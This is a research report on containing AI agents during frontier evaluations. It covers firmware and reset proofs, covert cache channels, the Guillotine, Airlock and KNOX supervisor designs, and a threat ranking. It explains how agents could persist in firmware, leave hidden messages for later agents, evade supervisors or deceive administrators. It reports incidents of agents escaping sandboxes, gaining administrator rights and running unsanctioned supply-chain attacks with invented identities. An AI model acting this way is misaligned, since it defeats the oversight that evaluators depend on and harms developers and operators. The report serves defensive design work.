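Rutkowska, a security researcher, proposed removing the places where unwanted code could persist. Her stateless laptop has no flash memory for firmware and, in its simplest form, no internal disk. The user carries all the firmware and the operating system on a small "trusted stick" and plugs it in before starting the laptop. The laptop cannot change the firmware or the system on the stick unless the user allows an update, for example with a physical switch. The user can also examine the stick's contents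 on another computer.

Malware could still take over the laptop while it was running, but once the memory had lost its contents, the malware would have nothing on the laptop to restart from. Rutkowska treats the processor as stateless because it has no rewritable flash. It does contain fuses, tiny links that can record a little data once, but she thinks these would be of very limited use to an attacker.

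Her paper is a design and reports no working prototype. The Register wrote that she thought such a laptop might not be very difficult to build, but the paper itself raises several practical problems:

- A processor reads its firmware before its memory or USB ports work, and expects the precise timing of a flash chip. An ordinary memory card would probably not do, so the stick needs a real flash chip or custom logic.
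- Several components need firmware at start-up, and the usual connection has no good way for them to share one chip.
- Intel's Management Engine, a small computer inside the company's processors, may not run if it can't write to its flash. The stick would then have to give it a writable, encrypted area.
- Normal disks have their own firmware and flash, so an internal disk would need a new, open design.
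- Separate graphics chips usually have their own flash too, and Rutkowska advises leaving them out.

In *Rutkowska*, rsidd (2015), a commenter on the news site LWN, stressed that the stick would not work with a generic computer. Someone has to manufacture the special hardware, and a laboratory that needs ten tool hosts is a small customer.

Rutkowska also objects to security chips that prevent owners from reading their firmware, because the owner can't tell what such a chip does. This objection applies to Titan, Nitro and most TPMs. Caliptra's open design partly addresses it, but an owner still can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published design. Rutkowska was worried about dishonest manufacturers as well as malware, but an evaluator who is mainly worried about an AI agent can accept a chip they can't inspect if it comes from a reputable company.

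An evaluator can partly protect firmware with ordinary parts by using a diskless tool host without add-in cards and keeping its start-up firmware in a socketed, write-protected chip. Some writable settings would remain, as would any management controller, so it would be wise to choose a board without one. The same approach won't work for a model server, which needs accelerators and their firmware.

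## Can a machine prove that it has been reset?

A small device can prove that it has erased its memory if the person checking knows exactly how much memory it has and no other computer can help it. An ordinary server is much harder to check, because many of its parts have their own processors and memory, and outsiders can't inspect most of its firmware.

A machine's own report that it has been reset is poor evidence, because hidden code that controls a tool host can give whatever answer a clean machine would give. Attestation avoids this problem by using a security chip, but the evaluator then has to trust the chip. Researchers have also tried methods that don't need such a chip, such as setting the machine a task that leaves no room for hidden code, or proving from a chip's design that a reset clears everything in it.

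### Filling the memory with random data

Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), proposed a test for small devices such as wireless sensors. A trusted computer, the verifier, carries it out:

1. The verifier generates as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and sends them.
2. The device stores them, overwriting everything it held before.
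3. The device sends the bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.
4. If they match, the verifier sends the new software.

Random data can't be compressed, so the device needs all its memory to store it. If hidden code keeps 20 bits of memory for itself, the device can't store 20 of the random bits and has to guess them, with a 1 in 2^20 chance (about one in a million) of getting them all right. If the code keeps k bits, the chance is 1 in 2^k, however clever the code is. For a ten-byte program, the chance is about 1 in 10^24.

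Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a keyed digest, a short value computed from the data using a key. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, and the device can't start the calculation without it, so it has to keep everything until then. With an ordinary digest, the device could process each piece of data as it arrived and then discard it. The keyed version relies on the strength of the cryptography as well as on the device's limited memory.

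In a test of the shorter version on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and computing the reply took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) tested seven such methods on three newer devices and found them feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds.

Perito and Tsudik's method also needs read-only memory for the program that receives the data and replies. The sensor they tested could make only 4 kilobytes of its memory read-only, but the program took up at least 11 kilobytes before any optimisation. The experiment therefore shows how fast the method is, but on a sensor that did not meet all the conditions of the proof.

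To save time, the verifier can ask for a digest of randomly chosen blocks. In the paper's example, the device has 5,120 blocks and the verifier checks 512. If hidden code occupies 51 blocks, the paper's formula gives a 99.4% chance of catching it (the paper prints 99.94%). But a message that fits in one 128-byte block would go undetected about nine times in ten. This makes random sampling a poor choice for an evaluator, since a short note may be all that one agent needs to leave for the next.

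### Memory size and outside help

The proof fails if the device has more memory than the verifier accounts for. Hidden code can move into the extra space while the device stores and returns the random data correctly. Servers have a lot of such space, including the spare flash in solid-state drives and the firmware chips on cards. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) notes that reading every physical block is the most reliable way to confirm a deletion in flash memory, but is far too slow and expensive in practice.

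The proof also fails if another computer can help. The device could forward the random data to a helper, which would store it and compute the reply. Perito and Tsudik assumed that the device communicates only with the verifier, and suggested jamming its radio to enforce this. Their proof of reset therefore depends on isolating the device. An air gap can isolate a tool host, but only if no other machine inside the gap could act as the helper.

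Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) weakened this condition in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. They developed three protocols for devices too cheap to include stronger protection, and proved them secure even when the device has outside helpers.

The test is impractical for a larger machine whose only connection is a serial console. Sending 64 gigabytes of random data at 115,200 baud would take 64 days. A one-gigabit network cable could carry it in under nine minutes, and would be safe if it ran only to the verifier. The evaluator can't save time by leaving the random data on a disc in the machine, because the machine could read the disc again instead of storing the data. Sending a short seed wouldn't work either, because the machine could regenerate the data from it.

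### A trustworthy start without secrets or special chips

*Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) has the more ambitious goal of showing that a machine's memory and registers contain exactly what the user chose, and that the user's code starts running from that state. The method needs no secret key, trusted chip or read-only memory, and it works against an attacker with unlimited computing power. However, it needs a full specification of the machine's chips and device controllers, and an outside source of truly random numbers.

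The verifier first has the machine fill its memory with chosen contents. It then sends random numbers, which fill the processor's general registers and define a calculation over the whole memory. The calculation treats the words in memory as the coefficients of a polynomial. In a toy version, the memory holds 4, 9 and 5, the random number is 3, and the machine keeps the remainder after dividing by 97:

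(4 × 3 + 9) × 3 + 5 = 68

If hidden code has changed the 9 to a 10, the result is 71. To give the right answer, the code would have to substitute the original 9 at the right moment, which takes extra instructions and somewhere to keep the 9. In the real version, the random numbers also scramble each word before the machine uses it.

Gligor and Woo proved lower limits on the time and space the calculation needs. In their model of a computer, the best program uses k + 22 words of storage and (6k − 4) × 6d steps, where k is the number of random numbers in the registers and d is the degree of the polynomial. With 16 registers and a degree of 1,000, that comes to 38 words and 552,000 steps. On a 32-bit machine, an attacker's chance of beating either limit is at most about one in 700 million. A correct answer that arrives exactly on time is therefore strong evidence that no hidden code interfered.

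Most computers contain several processors, and one that the verifier hasn't checked could help another pass the check while infected, or reinfect it afterwards. So all of them must do their calculations together and finish at almost the same time. Gligor and Woo assume at most 16 processor cores and device controllers. Under that assumption, malware on a 32-bit machine would have less than a one in eight million chance of surviving one round, and a negligible chance of surviving two.

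The practical evidence is much weaker than the mathematics. The researchers timed the calculation on one small ARM computer with 512 megabytes of memory, and it took close to 700 seconds. At that speed, one processor would need about 25 hours to cover 64 gigabytes. They did not report a trial of the whole procedure on a machine with several devices. Precise timing also requires a direct connection to the machine's main internal bus, because the verifier can't send its messages through a network card that might be compromised. *TrustCheckpoints* (2025) proposes a similar root of trust, also for embedded devices.

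### Proving that a reset works before anyone needs it

Athalye, Belay and colleagues (2019) took the other approach in *Notary*. Notary is a small device on which a user approves sensitive operations, such as Bitcoin payments. It can run programs from developers who don't trust one another, so one program must not be able to affect the next or read its data.

Notary runs programs one at a time on a dedicated processor. A second processor stores the programs and controls the first one's reset wire, and a third handles USB. Only serial lines and reset wires connect the three. A malicious program can take over the first processor completely, but it can't reach the flash memory where the other programs are stored. Before the next program starts, Notary resets the first processor and runs a short clean-up routine on it from read-only memory.

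Athalye and colleagues proved that this routine leaves nothing behind. Their condition, slightly simplified, is that for any two starting states s and s′:

state after reset and n cycles from s = state after reset and n cycles from s′

If a reset always leaves the machine in the same state, whatever ran before, the next program can't learn anything about the last one. The researchers gave a description of the chip's circuits to an automatic solver, which searched for two starting states that still differed after the reset. Whenever it found a pair, they worked out what had survived and added code to clear it.

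The reset signal alone left a lot of old data in the machine. The solver found old values in the general registers, the instruction decoder and the circuits that control the input and output pins, and the signal doesn't clear main memory either. After the researchers added code to clear the registers, some data remained in the circuits that write to memory. They removed it with a dummy write to read-only memory, a step a programmer would have been unlikely to think of without the solver. The final routine has 58 instructions and takes 3.6 milliseconds. A complete switch between programs takes 134 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent loading the new program.

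Cutting the power isn't a perfect substitute. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier experiments that recovered images from SRAM, the memory processors use for internal storage, after several minutes without power. An evaluator who unplugs a tool host should therefore wait longer than a minute if the schedule allows.

The proof covers a simple processor called PicoRV32, 128 kilobytes of memory, a small read-only memory and a few connections. PicoRV32 has a public circuit design and uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. The researchers ran it on a reprogrammable chip. They did not verify the other two processors in their prototype, which were ordinary ones. The proof also relies on the solver being correct and on the physical circuits matching their description.

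The usual way to verify a processor is to check that it follows its specification, as *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) does for another small processor. That would not have been enough here, because the RISC-V specification leaves most of a processor's state undefined after a reset, as Athalye and colleagues point out. A processor can therefore follow the specification perfectly and still keep old data.

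### State that software can't see

PicoRV32 is unusually easy to clear because it has little hidden state. Faster processors keep copies of recent data in caches and record which way a program's branches usually go. Software can't read this state directly, but it affects how long later instructions take. One program can leave a message by filling part of a cache, and the next can read it by timing its own memory accesses.

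In *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues measured five covert channels on a processor called Ariane. Each channel carried between 0.4 and 4 bits per round, in which the two programs each ran once. If the processor switched programs every millisecond, it would complete 500 rounds a second, and the data cache alone could carry 833 bits a second, enough to leak a 1,024-bit key in just over a second.

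They then tried several ways of clearing the data cache. The last two use an instruction they added to the processor. The times are for a full switch between programs.

| Method | Data-cache leak, in thousandths of a bit | Processor cycles per switch |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 1,667 | 1,180 |
| Existing instructions, which overwrite the cache | 516 | 51,877 |
| New instruction, first version | 10, still above the noise | Not reported |
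| New instruction, final version | None detectable | 1,502 |

The first version marked the cache as empty but did not reset the circuit that chooses which entry to replace next. That circuit's state depended on what the previous program had done, so a faint signal remained. The final version also reset this circuit and similar ones elsewhere, and closed all five channels as far as the researchers could measure. It added about 320 cycles to each switch, or less than 1% of the processor's time at a thousand switches a second.

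These measurements can't rule out a channel that nobody thought to test. Wistoff and Schneider (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, therefore cleared all of the core's hidden state instead of only the parts that seemed dangerous, which reduced performance by about 2%. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, extended the method to the OpenC910, a faster and more complicated open processor, and measured a 1% reduction.

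An evaluator who cuts the power for long enough between agents doesn't need this instruction, because the processor loses its hidden state without power. The instruction would be more useful when two agents take turns on the same processor in separate virtual machines, since restoring a snapshot doesn't clear the physical caches.

### The distance to a real server

| Work | What the researchers tested | What a server lacks |
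|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | A sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory | An exact count of all writable memory |
| Gligor and Woo | One ARM computer with 512 megabytes | Full public specifications and a verifier on the main bus |
| Athalye and colleagues | A simple processor with 128 kilobytes | An open design small enough for the solver |
| Wistoff and colleagues | One open processor core | An instruction that clears all hidden state |

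More computing power wouldn't close most of these gaps. A proof about the main processor doesn't cover a server's management controller, drives or network cards. Gligor and Woo's limit of 16 devices is also low for a large server, which may have more than a hundred processor cores.

A reset is hardest to prove for accelerators. Gligor and Woo leave graphics chips out of their count because, they argue, malware there can't survive a loss of power. That may be true of the chip's working memory, but the argument doesn't cover the firmware stored on modern accelerator boards. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues also warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that an attacker who controls the server can reset or forge the accelerator's activity counters.

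In recent work, Monfared and colleagues test whether data is in an accelerator's memory by timing a calculation that would run more slowly if the data were elsewhere. Their method resembles the timed tests for small devices and might be adaptable into a test of erasure. But the researchers built it to detect how people are using accelerators, and they describe the results as indicators rather than proofs.

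*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces how Nvidia's accelerators erase memory in their confidential computing mode. The driver signs the erase commands it sends to a security processor inside the accelerator, so other software cannot tamper with them. The study found no corresponding keys to protect the data that the security processor sends back. An evaluator who relies on this feature therefore has no independent evidence that the memory is empty.

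Outsiders can inspect the reset circuits in open-source chip designs. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) reports a fault in the reset circuits of an open-source graphics processor. For one cycle, parts of the chip received an undefined reset signal, so circuits that should have been held in reset could start running. The researchers found and corrected the fault after they restored an automatic check that somebody had switched off. This isn't evidence that commercial accelerators have the same fault, but outsiders can't examine those designs to find out.

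The condition that no other computer can help is also hard to check in a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable that carries information in or out of a cluster and recording a digest of all the traffic. They designed the method to verify international agreements on AI, but it could also show whether a cluster had outside help during an erasure test. The taps would not stop machines inside the cluster from helping one another. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

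For now, an evaluator with an ordinary server gets better evidence of a reset by removing the server's storage and reading its firmware chips on another computer than by relying on proof from the server itself. Notary's layout is easier to adopt than its proof. A small separate computer can hold the reference image, control the tool host's power, and exchange data with the host only over a serial line. An agent that takes over the tool host then has no direct way to alter the image or prevent the reset.

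## What hardware designs have been proposed for containing AI models?

Most hardware proposals for containing an AI put a supervisor between the AI and the outside world, on parts of the machine the AI can't control. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues sorted the available methods into five kinds: physical isolation, restrictions built into a programming language, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulation, in which a program slowly imitates a processor one instruction at a time. They advised developers to combine different kinds, because methods of the same kind tend to have similar weaknesses. Every major sandbox and virtual machine product they checked had had a critical flaw within the previous two years.

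In their guidelines, Babcock and colleagues expected an advanced AI to run on a cluster of connected machines, each with a trusted enforcement program beside the untrusted AI. Graphics drivers particularly worried them, and they suggested checking and limiting the commands that reach the graphics chips, or modifying open-source drivers, but they weren't sure how best to reduce the risk. They thought responsible developers might accept specialised hardware if it kept costs within the same order of magnitude, but they didn't design any.

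### Guillotine: separate processors for the model and its supervisor

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a detailed hardware design for containing AI models. The design is meant to contain a finished model that may study its sandbox to find a way out, or try to make itself more intelligent without limit. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the virtual machines share processor cores and caches, so a program in a virtual machine can learn about the hypervisor by timing its own operations. Guillotine gives the hypervisor separate cores and memory, with no wiring that would let the model's cores access them.

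The supervisor can pause a model core, read and change the model's memory, run the core one instruction at a time, or turn it off. It can also prevent the model from adding new program code while running. To stop a model from leaving messages for itself in caches and similar places, the supervisor can force a core to clear all its hidden state. This idea draws on work by Wistoff and colleagues. The paper describes this clearing only for processor cores, so it doesn't solve the problem of resetting an accelerator.

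The model's cores have no direct connection to any device. If a model needs a document from a database, for example, the request goes through these steps:

1. A model core writes the request into a small area of memory that both sides share.
2. The core signals the supervisor. A filter limits these signals, so the model can't keep the supervisor busy with a flood of them.
3. The supervisor reads the request and decides whether it is reasonable.
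4. If it is, the supervisor operates the network card itself and puts the result in the shared memory.
5. The supervisor signals the model core, which reads the result.

Requests to storage and accelerators follow the same route, so the supervisor can log everything that goes in and out and pass it to a program that looks for misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues do not specify which detector to use. It might filter prompts and answers, or interrupt the model's calculation when it reaches a dangerous part of the neural network.

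The supervisor can be simpler than an ordinary hypervisor because it doesn't have to share processor cores among competing programs. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove mathematically that the supervisor is free of certain errors, as others have done for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. If the supervisor detects a fault in itself, it restarts with the model offline.

A Guillotine machine also identifies itself whenever it opens a network connection, so the computer at the other end can treat it as untrusted. Guillotine machines refuse connections from each other, to stop their models from improving one another. Before loading a model, the operator's console uses attestation to check that the chips and the supervisor are genuine.

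### Six levels of isolation and seven administrators

Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its permitted devices under supervision | Not needed |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more | Yes |
| Severed | The model loses all its devices but keeps its power, so the supervisor can examine its memory | Yes |
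| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Yes |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the mechanism damages the cables | Only by replacing the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or another method destroys the machines and the equipment around them | No |

Seven administrators control the isolation level from a console with its own wires to the supervisor's cores. At least five must agree to relax the isolation, but three can tighten it. The supervisor's software can only tighten it.

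A model that has deceived four of the seven administrators can't get itself released, and the other three can still shut it down. It would have to deceive five to get released and prevent a shutdown. If it had a one-in-ten chance of deceiving each administrator, and they judged independently, it would deceive five or more about once in 5,700 attempts.

The console and the supervisor's cores also exchange a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline, so a model can't free itself by cutting off the console. The drawbacks are that a loose cable also stops the model, and that going offline clears the main memory, which investigators could have examined if the model had only been severed.

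### Can Guillotine work?

Guillotine needs processors that don't exist. Mickens and colleagues published it as a proposal without a prototype, so nobody has measured its speed or tested whether real chips would keep the supervisor separate from the system it supervises. An evaluator can get much of that separation by connecting two ordinary computers with a serial line, as in Notary's layout, but the supervising computer then can't pause the tool host's processor or read its memory the way Guillotine's supervisor could.

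Supervision could also be slow. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* argues that sending every device request through the supervisor could create a serious bottleneck, and that the proposal doesn't address this. Edera sells a competing kind of hypervisor, but the objection is reasonable because accelerators do most of a model's calculation. If supervision added ten microseconds to each accelerator command and a model needed 1,000 commands to produce a word, each word would take ten milliseconds longer, and a model that produced 100 words a second would slow to 50. Software could save time by bundling commands into one request, but the supervisor would then have to check a more complicated request.

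Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They propose that governments require it for the riskiest models and reduce the legal liability of companies that follow the rules but still cause harm. They also acknowledge that verifying the supervisor mathematically takes a great deal of labour, but consider it worthwhile given the danger. Neither argument shows that Guillotine would be fast enough to use.

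The detector is another weakness, because the supervisor can stop only what somebody has forbidden or what the detector recognises. Edera notes that each new kind of model might need a different detector, and that a model able to write convincing emails can cause harm without escaping. The same limit would have applied at OpenAI in July 2026, because the agents had permission to use the package service and a supervisor would have had to recognise that they were misusing it.

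Edera also questions whether the threat is realistic. The original paper acknowledges that its discussion is speculative, since the dangerous systems it describes did not exist in 2025, but uses the examples of climate change and social media to argue that waiting for harm before acting can have serious consequences. After the July incidents, Mickens recalled in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that some people had dismissed such work a year earlier as guarding against a "sci-fi eventuality". The incidents support his concern about sandbox escapes, but they are much weaker evidence that data centres might need to be destroyed, since OpenAI and AISI both stopped their agents without damaging any equipment.

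### Shutdown and destruction as safeguards

A physical shutdown works even if the agent controls all the software on the machine, as long as it doesn't control the switch. For a tool host, the evaluator needs only a power outlet and a cable that a person or separate computer can disconnect. A timer on the outlet could act as a heartbeat by cutting the power unless the supervising computer keeps resetting it.

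Moving from offline to decapitation helps if the attacker might control the console. The attacker could usually reconnect a cable with the same switch that disconnected it, but could not repair a severed cable remotely. An evaluator can get the same protection by removing the cable from the room.

Destroying the machines adds less protection. It doesn't affect copies of the model that are already outside the building, and it eliminates evidence that investigators would need to find them. Using fire or flooding could also injure staff. The main remaining reason to destroy the machines is that someone might switch them back on or unwanted code might remain in their firmware. If the machine is a cheap tool host, scrapping it solves both problems.

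A destruction system could also be used when it shouldn't be. The proposal requires no more votes for the two destructive levels than for the others, so the three votes that can put a model on probation could also burn down the data centre. If each administrator had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong or deceived, three or more of the seven would be wrong about once in 39 decisions. Three dishonest administrators, or an outsider with their credentials, could use the system for sabotage. It would be safer to let three people order any reversible step and require more to order an irreversible one.

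A reader commenting on Schneier's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), a short notice about Guillotine, suggested a blow-out preventer, which seals an oil well going out of control, as a milder comparison. Other proposals put a similar safeguard inside the accelerator. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each chip, so that tampering with one wouldn't defeat the switch. Several parties might then have to approve the chip's use.

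*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing selected work on the chip instead of stopping it. Slowing would do less harm than a shutdown after a false alarm. But a slow model can still send a short harmful message, so throttling can't replace control over the machine's connections.

### Airlock: two protected virtual machines

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a more practical design, which runs the agent and its tools in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor in another. The hardware protects each machine's memory and processor state from the other machine and from the server's own operating system and hypervisor.

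If an ordinary sandbox's supervisor shares a kernel with the agent, an agent that takes over the kernel can rewrite the sandbox's rules and logs. Airlock addresses this weakness, and an agent in it that gained administrator rights on its virtual machine, as two did at OpenAI in July, would still have no network card or disk it could use directly.

All network traffic and file access go through the supervisor's virtual machine, which checks them against the user's rules. Modified firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, because shared memory might help the agent get around the supervisor. When an online service requires a password, the agent has only a fake one. The supervisor checks the destination, opens the connection and substitutes the real password, so the agent can use the service without having that password.

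The supervisor also sends its log to an append-only record outside the machine, and holds back each new encrypted web connection until the record confirms the entry. An agent that later broke into the supervisor could add false entries but couldn't alter the earlier ones. It might still be able to hide the last few seconds of file accesses and unencrypted requests. The log adds an entry every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

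### What the researchers built and measured

Abdollahi and colleagues built a working prototype for Arm processors, but no commercial processor with the necessary protection was available. They used an emulator to check that the software worked, and measured its speed on a small Radxa board, where software imitated the missing hardware. The speed measurements are therefore approximate, and the researchers didn't test the hardware barrier the design depends on. They analysed the design's security on paper and reported no trial in which an agent tried to break out.

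The slowdown test ran the OpenClaw agent on 12 tasks, six times each. The agent connected over the internet to its model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI hosted. The ordinary set-up kept the agent and the supervisor in a single virtual machine.

| Measurement | Ordinary set-up | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the external log |
| Time spent on local work, per task | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
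| Speed of bulk transfers between agent and supervisor | Full speed | 51 to 70% lower |
| Reading and writing files, except writes forced to disk | Full speed | At most 14% slower |
| Small writes forced to disk at once | Full speed | 35% fewer per second |

The whole task took only 7% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. A task with large downloads or constant disk writes would slow down more. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct, and the number of steps varied between runs, so small differences in total time are weak evidence. Still, a delay of a few seconds per task would be acceptable in most evaluations.

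### What Airlock leaves out

Airlock's threat model excludes physical attacks, which suits an evaluator defending against software. It also excludes hardware and firmware flaws, which is more serious because the two virtual machines share a processor, and an agent that found such a flaw might get past the barrier between them. An agent and a compromised host could also pass messages through timing or shared caches. Abdollahi and colleagues reduced these opportunities but didn't eliminate them.

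The supervisor's virtual machine contains a complete Linux kernel, all of which is part of the trusted computing base. The agent can interact with the kernel only through the file and network connections, so it would be unable to reach most of the kernel's flaws. But the code that serves those connections has to handle anything a hostile agent sends.

The design also does not prevent an agent from misusing a service that the rules allow, such as the package service at OpenAI or the internet access in AISI's July evaluation. Airlock does not by itself protect stored data from being altered or replaced with an older copy. The researchers made a first attempt to add this protection with a separate system called ShieldFS.

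Airlock isn't designed to reset a machine. An evaluator would have to restore the agent's files between runs and deal with the server's firmware separately. The files are easier to restore because they are stored on the supervisor's machine.

### Designs for existing chips, and a comparison

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a related design, a sandbox for regulators built on Intel's version of confidential virtual machines and an Nvidia H100 data-centre accelerator. For each task, KNOX draws up a list of permitted actions and blocks anything else. It produces signed evidence that several regulators can check without seeing the weights, and this attestation adds less than 1% to the running time. However, Duddu and colleagues assume that the model comes from a trusted source and that the attacker can only feed it malicious outside data, assumptions that an evaluator who doubts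 the model can't make.

The supervisor could also run on a separate chip. NVIDIA (2026) announced Sentry, which monitors agents and controls their access from its BlueField hardware. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that Airlock's checks could run on a similar chip. This would give the supervisor its own processor, much as in Guillotine, without redesigning the main processor. The evaluator would then have to trust the separate chip's firmware.

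It is uncertain how well confidential computing would withstand a very capable attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that it offers some security but wasn't designed for sustained attacks of this kind. The agenda proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the model's weights and do all its calculations inside. Outside software could use only a few fixed functions. By contrast, RAND calls for confidential computing at the top two of its security levels for protecting weights.

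The table compares the main designs. "Physically separate" means that the parts don't share a chip or a connection.

| Design | What the evaluator must trust | What is physically separate | What it resets | Does it work with today's accelerators? | Has anyone built it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues' guidelines | Enough of the layers to stop an escape | The cluster and the internet | The AI's knowledge of its researchers, with no detailed method | Yes, but the drivers are a risk | No |
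| Guillotine | New chips, the supervisor, the detector, the switches and at least three of seven administrators | The supervisor's cores, memory and control wires | The hidden state of the model's processor cores | Unclear; it needs new processors to supervise them | No |
| Airlock | The processor, its firmware and the supervisor's whole virtual machine | Nothing; both virtual machines share a processor | Nothing; reset is not one of its goals | Yes, if the model runs elsewhere | A prototype, without the protective hardware |
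| KNOX | Intel's and Nvidia's hardware, and the model itself | Nothing beyond the usual separation of processor and accelerator | Reset is not one of its stated requirements | Yes, on an H100 | A prototype |

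## Which threats are realistic in a frontier evaluation, and what do the defences cost?

The most realistic threats are connections that an agent can misuse, people it can persuade, and files that remain after a run. AI agents have already exploited connections and leftover files in incidents, and have tried to deceive real people. Most defences against these threats are cheap. Air-gapped accelerators and manual firmware checks after every run cost much more.

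### How well current models attack networks

The best recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which represents the IT systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but not into this one.

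AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost in model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
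| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a much easier simulation, a small, weakly defended network with a planted route.

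Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. No security team monitored the network or responded to the attack. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login details. The next version will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

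These limits matter less to an evaluator than to a company worried about intruders. The evaluator has already put the agent inside by running it on a tool host, possibly with nobody watching it closely, as in AISI's own July tests. The result is therefore fairly direct evidence that an agent with a foothold on a connected research network could take over more of it.

A failure on Zero Energy is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but it was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompts. AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models that passed.

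The security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find previously unreported flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. Some attacks on real systems therefore still seem to be beyond these models, but an evaluator can't assume that attacking a particular tool host would count as an Elite challenge.

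AISI has also had models attack a copy of its own research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to reach data that the researcher should not see. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a way to reach other users' work and data for less than £150 in tokens. The route combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal. The copy held no real data, but the same weakness existed in the platform that AISI's researchers were using. AISI has fixed the flaws.

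Most real breakouts have needed less skill than this. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as using exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Evaluators should therefore remove stray passwords and unnecessary connections before defending against exotic attacks.

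Ability matters only if the agent uses it against something outside the task. To measure how often that happens, AISI ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated evaluations where it could attack open-source projects that were out of bounds. It did so in 29.2% of them (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). This was a higher rate than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and the agent invented identities to deceive developers (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*). AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity and built the scenarios to resemble the recent incidents, so the rate in an ordinary coding test is probably much lower.

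### Has a model altered firmware to persist?

OpenAI's and AISI's accounts of their 2026 incidents describe no change to firmware.

This is weak evidence that agents can't or won't alter firmware. The agents at OpenAI could already keep their messages and tools in the package service, and the agents at AISI never left their virtual machines. An operator could also have missed a firmware change, since reimaging doesn't reveal it.

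AI models found the 18-year-old flaw in the EDK II start-up code, which is some evidence that they could learn to attack firmware. An attacker also has to write code that runs on that exact board and survives there. But LoJax showed that software alone can do this on a badly protected machine, and a capable agent could spend days on the problem at little cost.

### Ranking the threats

The table ranks eight threats by how likely they are to affect an evaluation of a current frontier model. The ranking is a judgment based mainly on what AI agents have already done, and then on how much an agent would need to attempt each one.

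| Threat | Public evidence | What the agent needs | Main defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Network paths and shared services | Agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a package service | A link to any machine that has other links | An air gap around the tool hosts and their services | Staff time to move files; no live internet |
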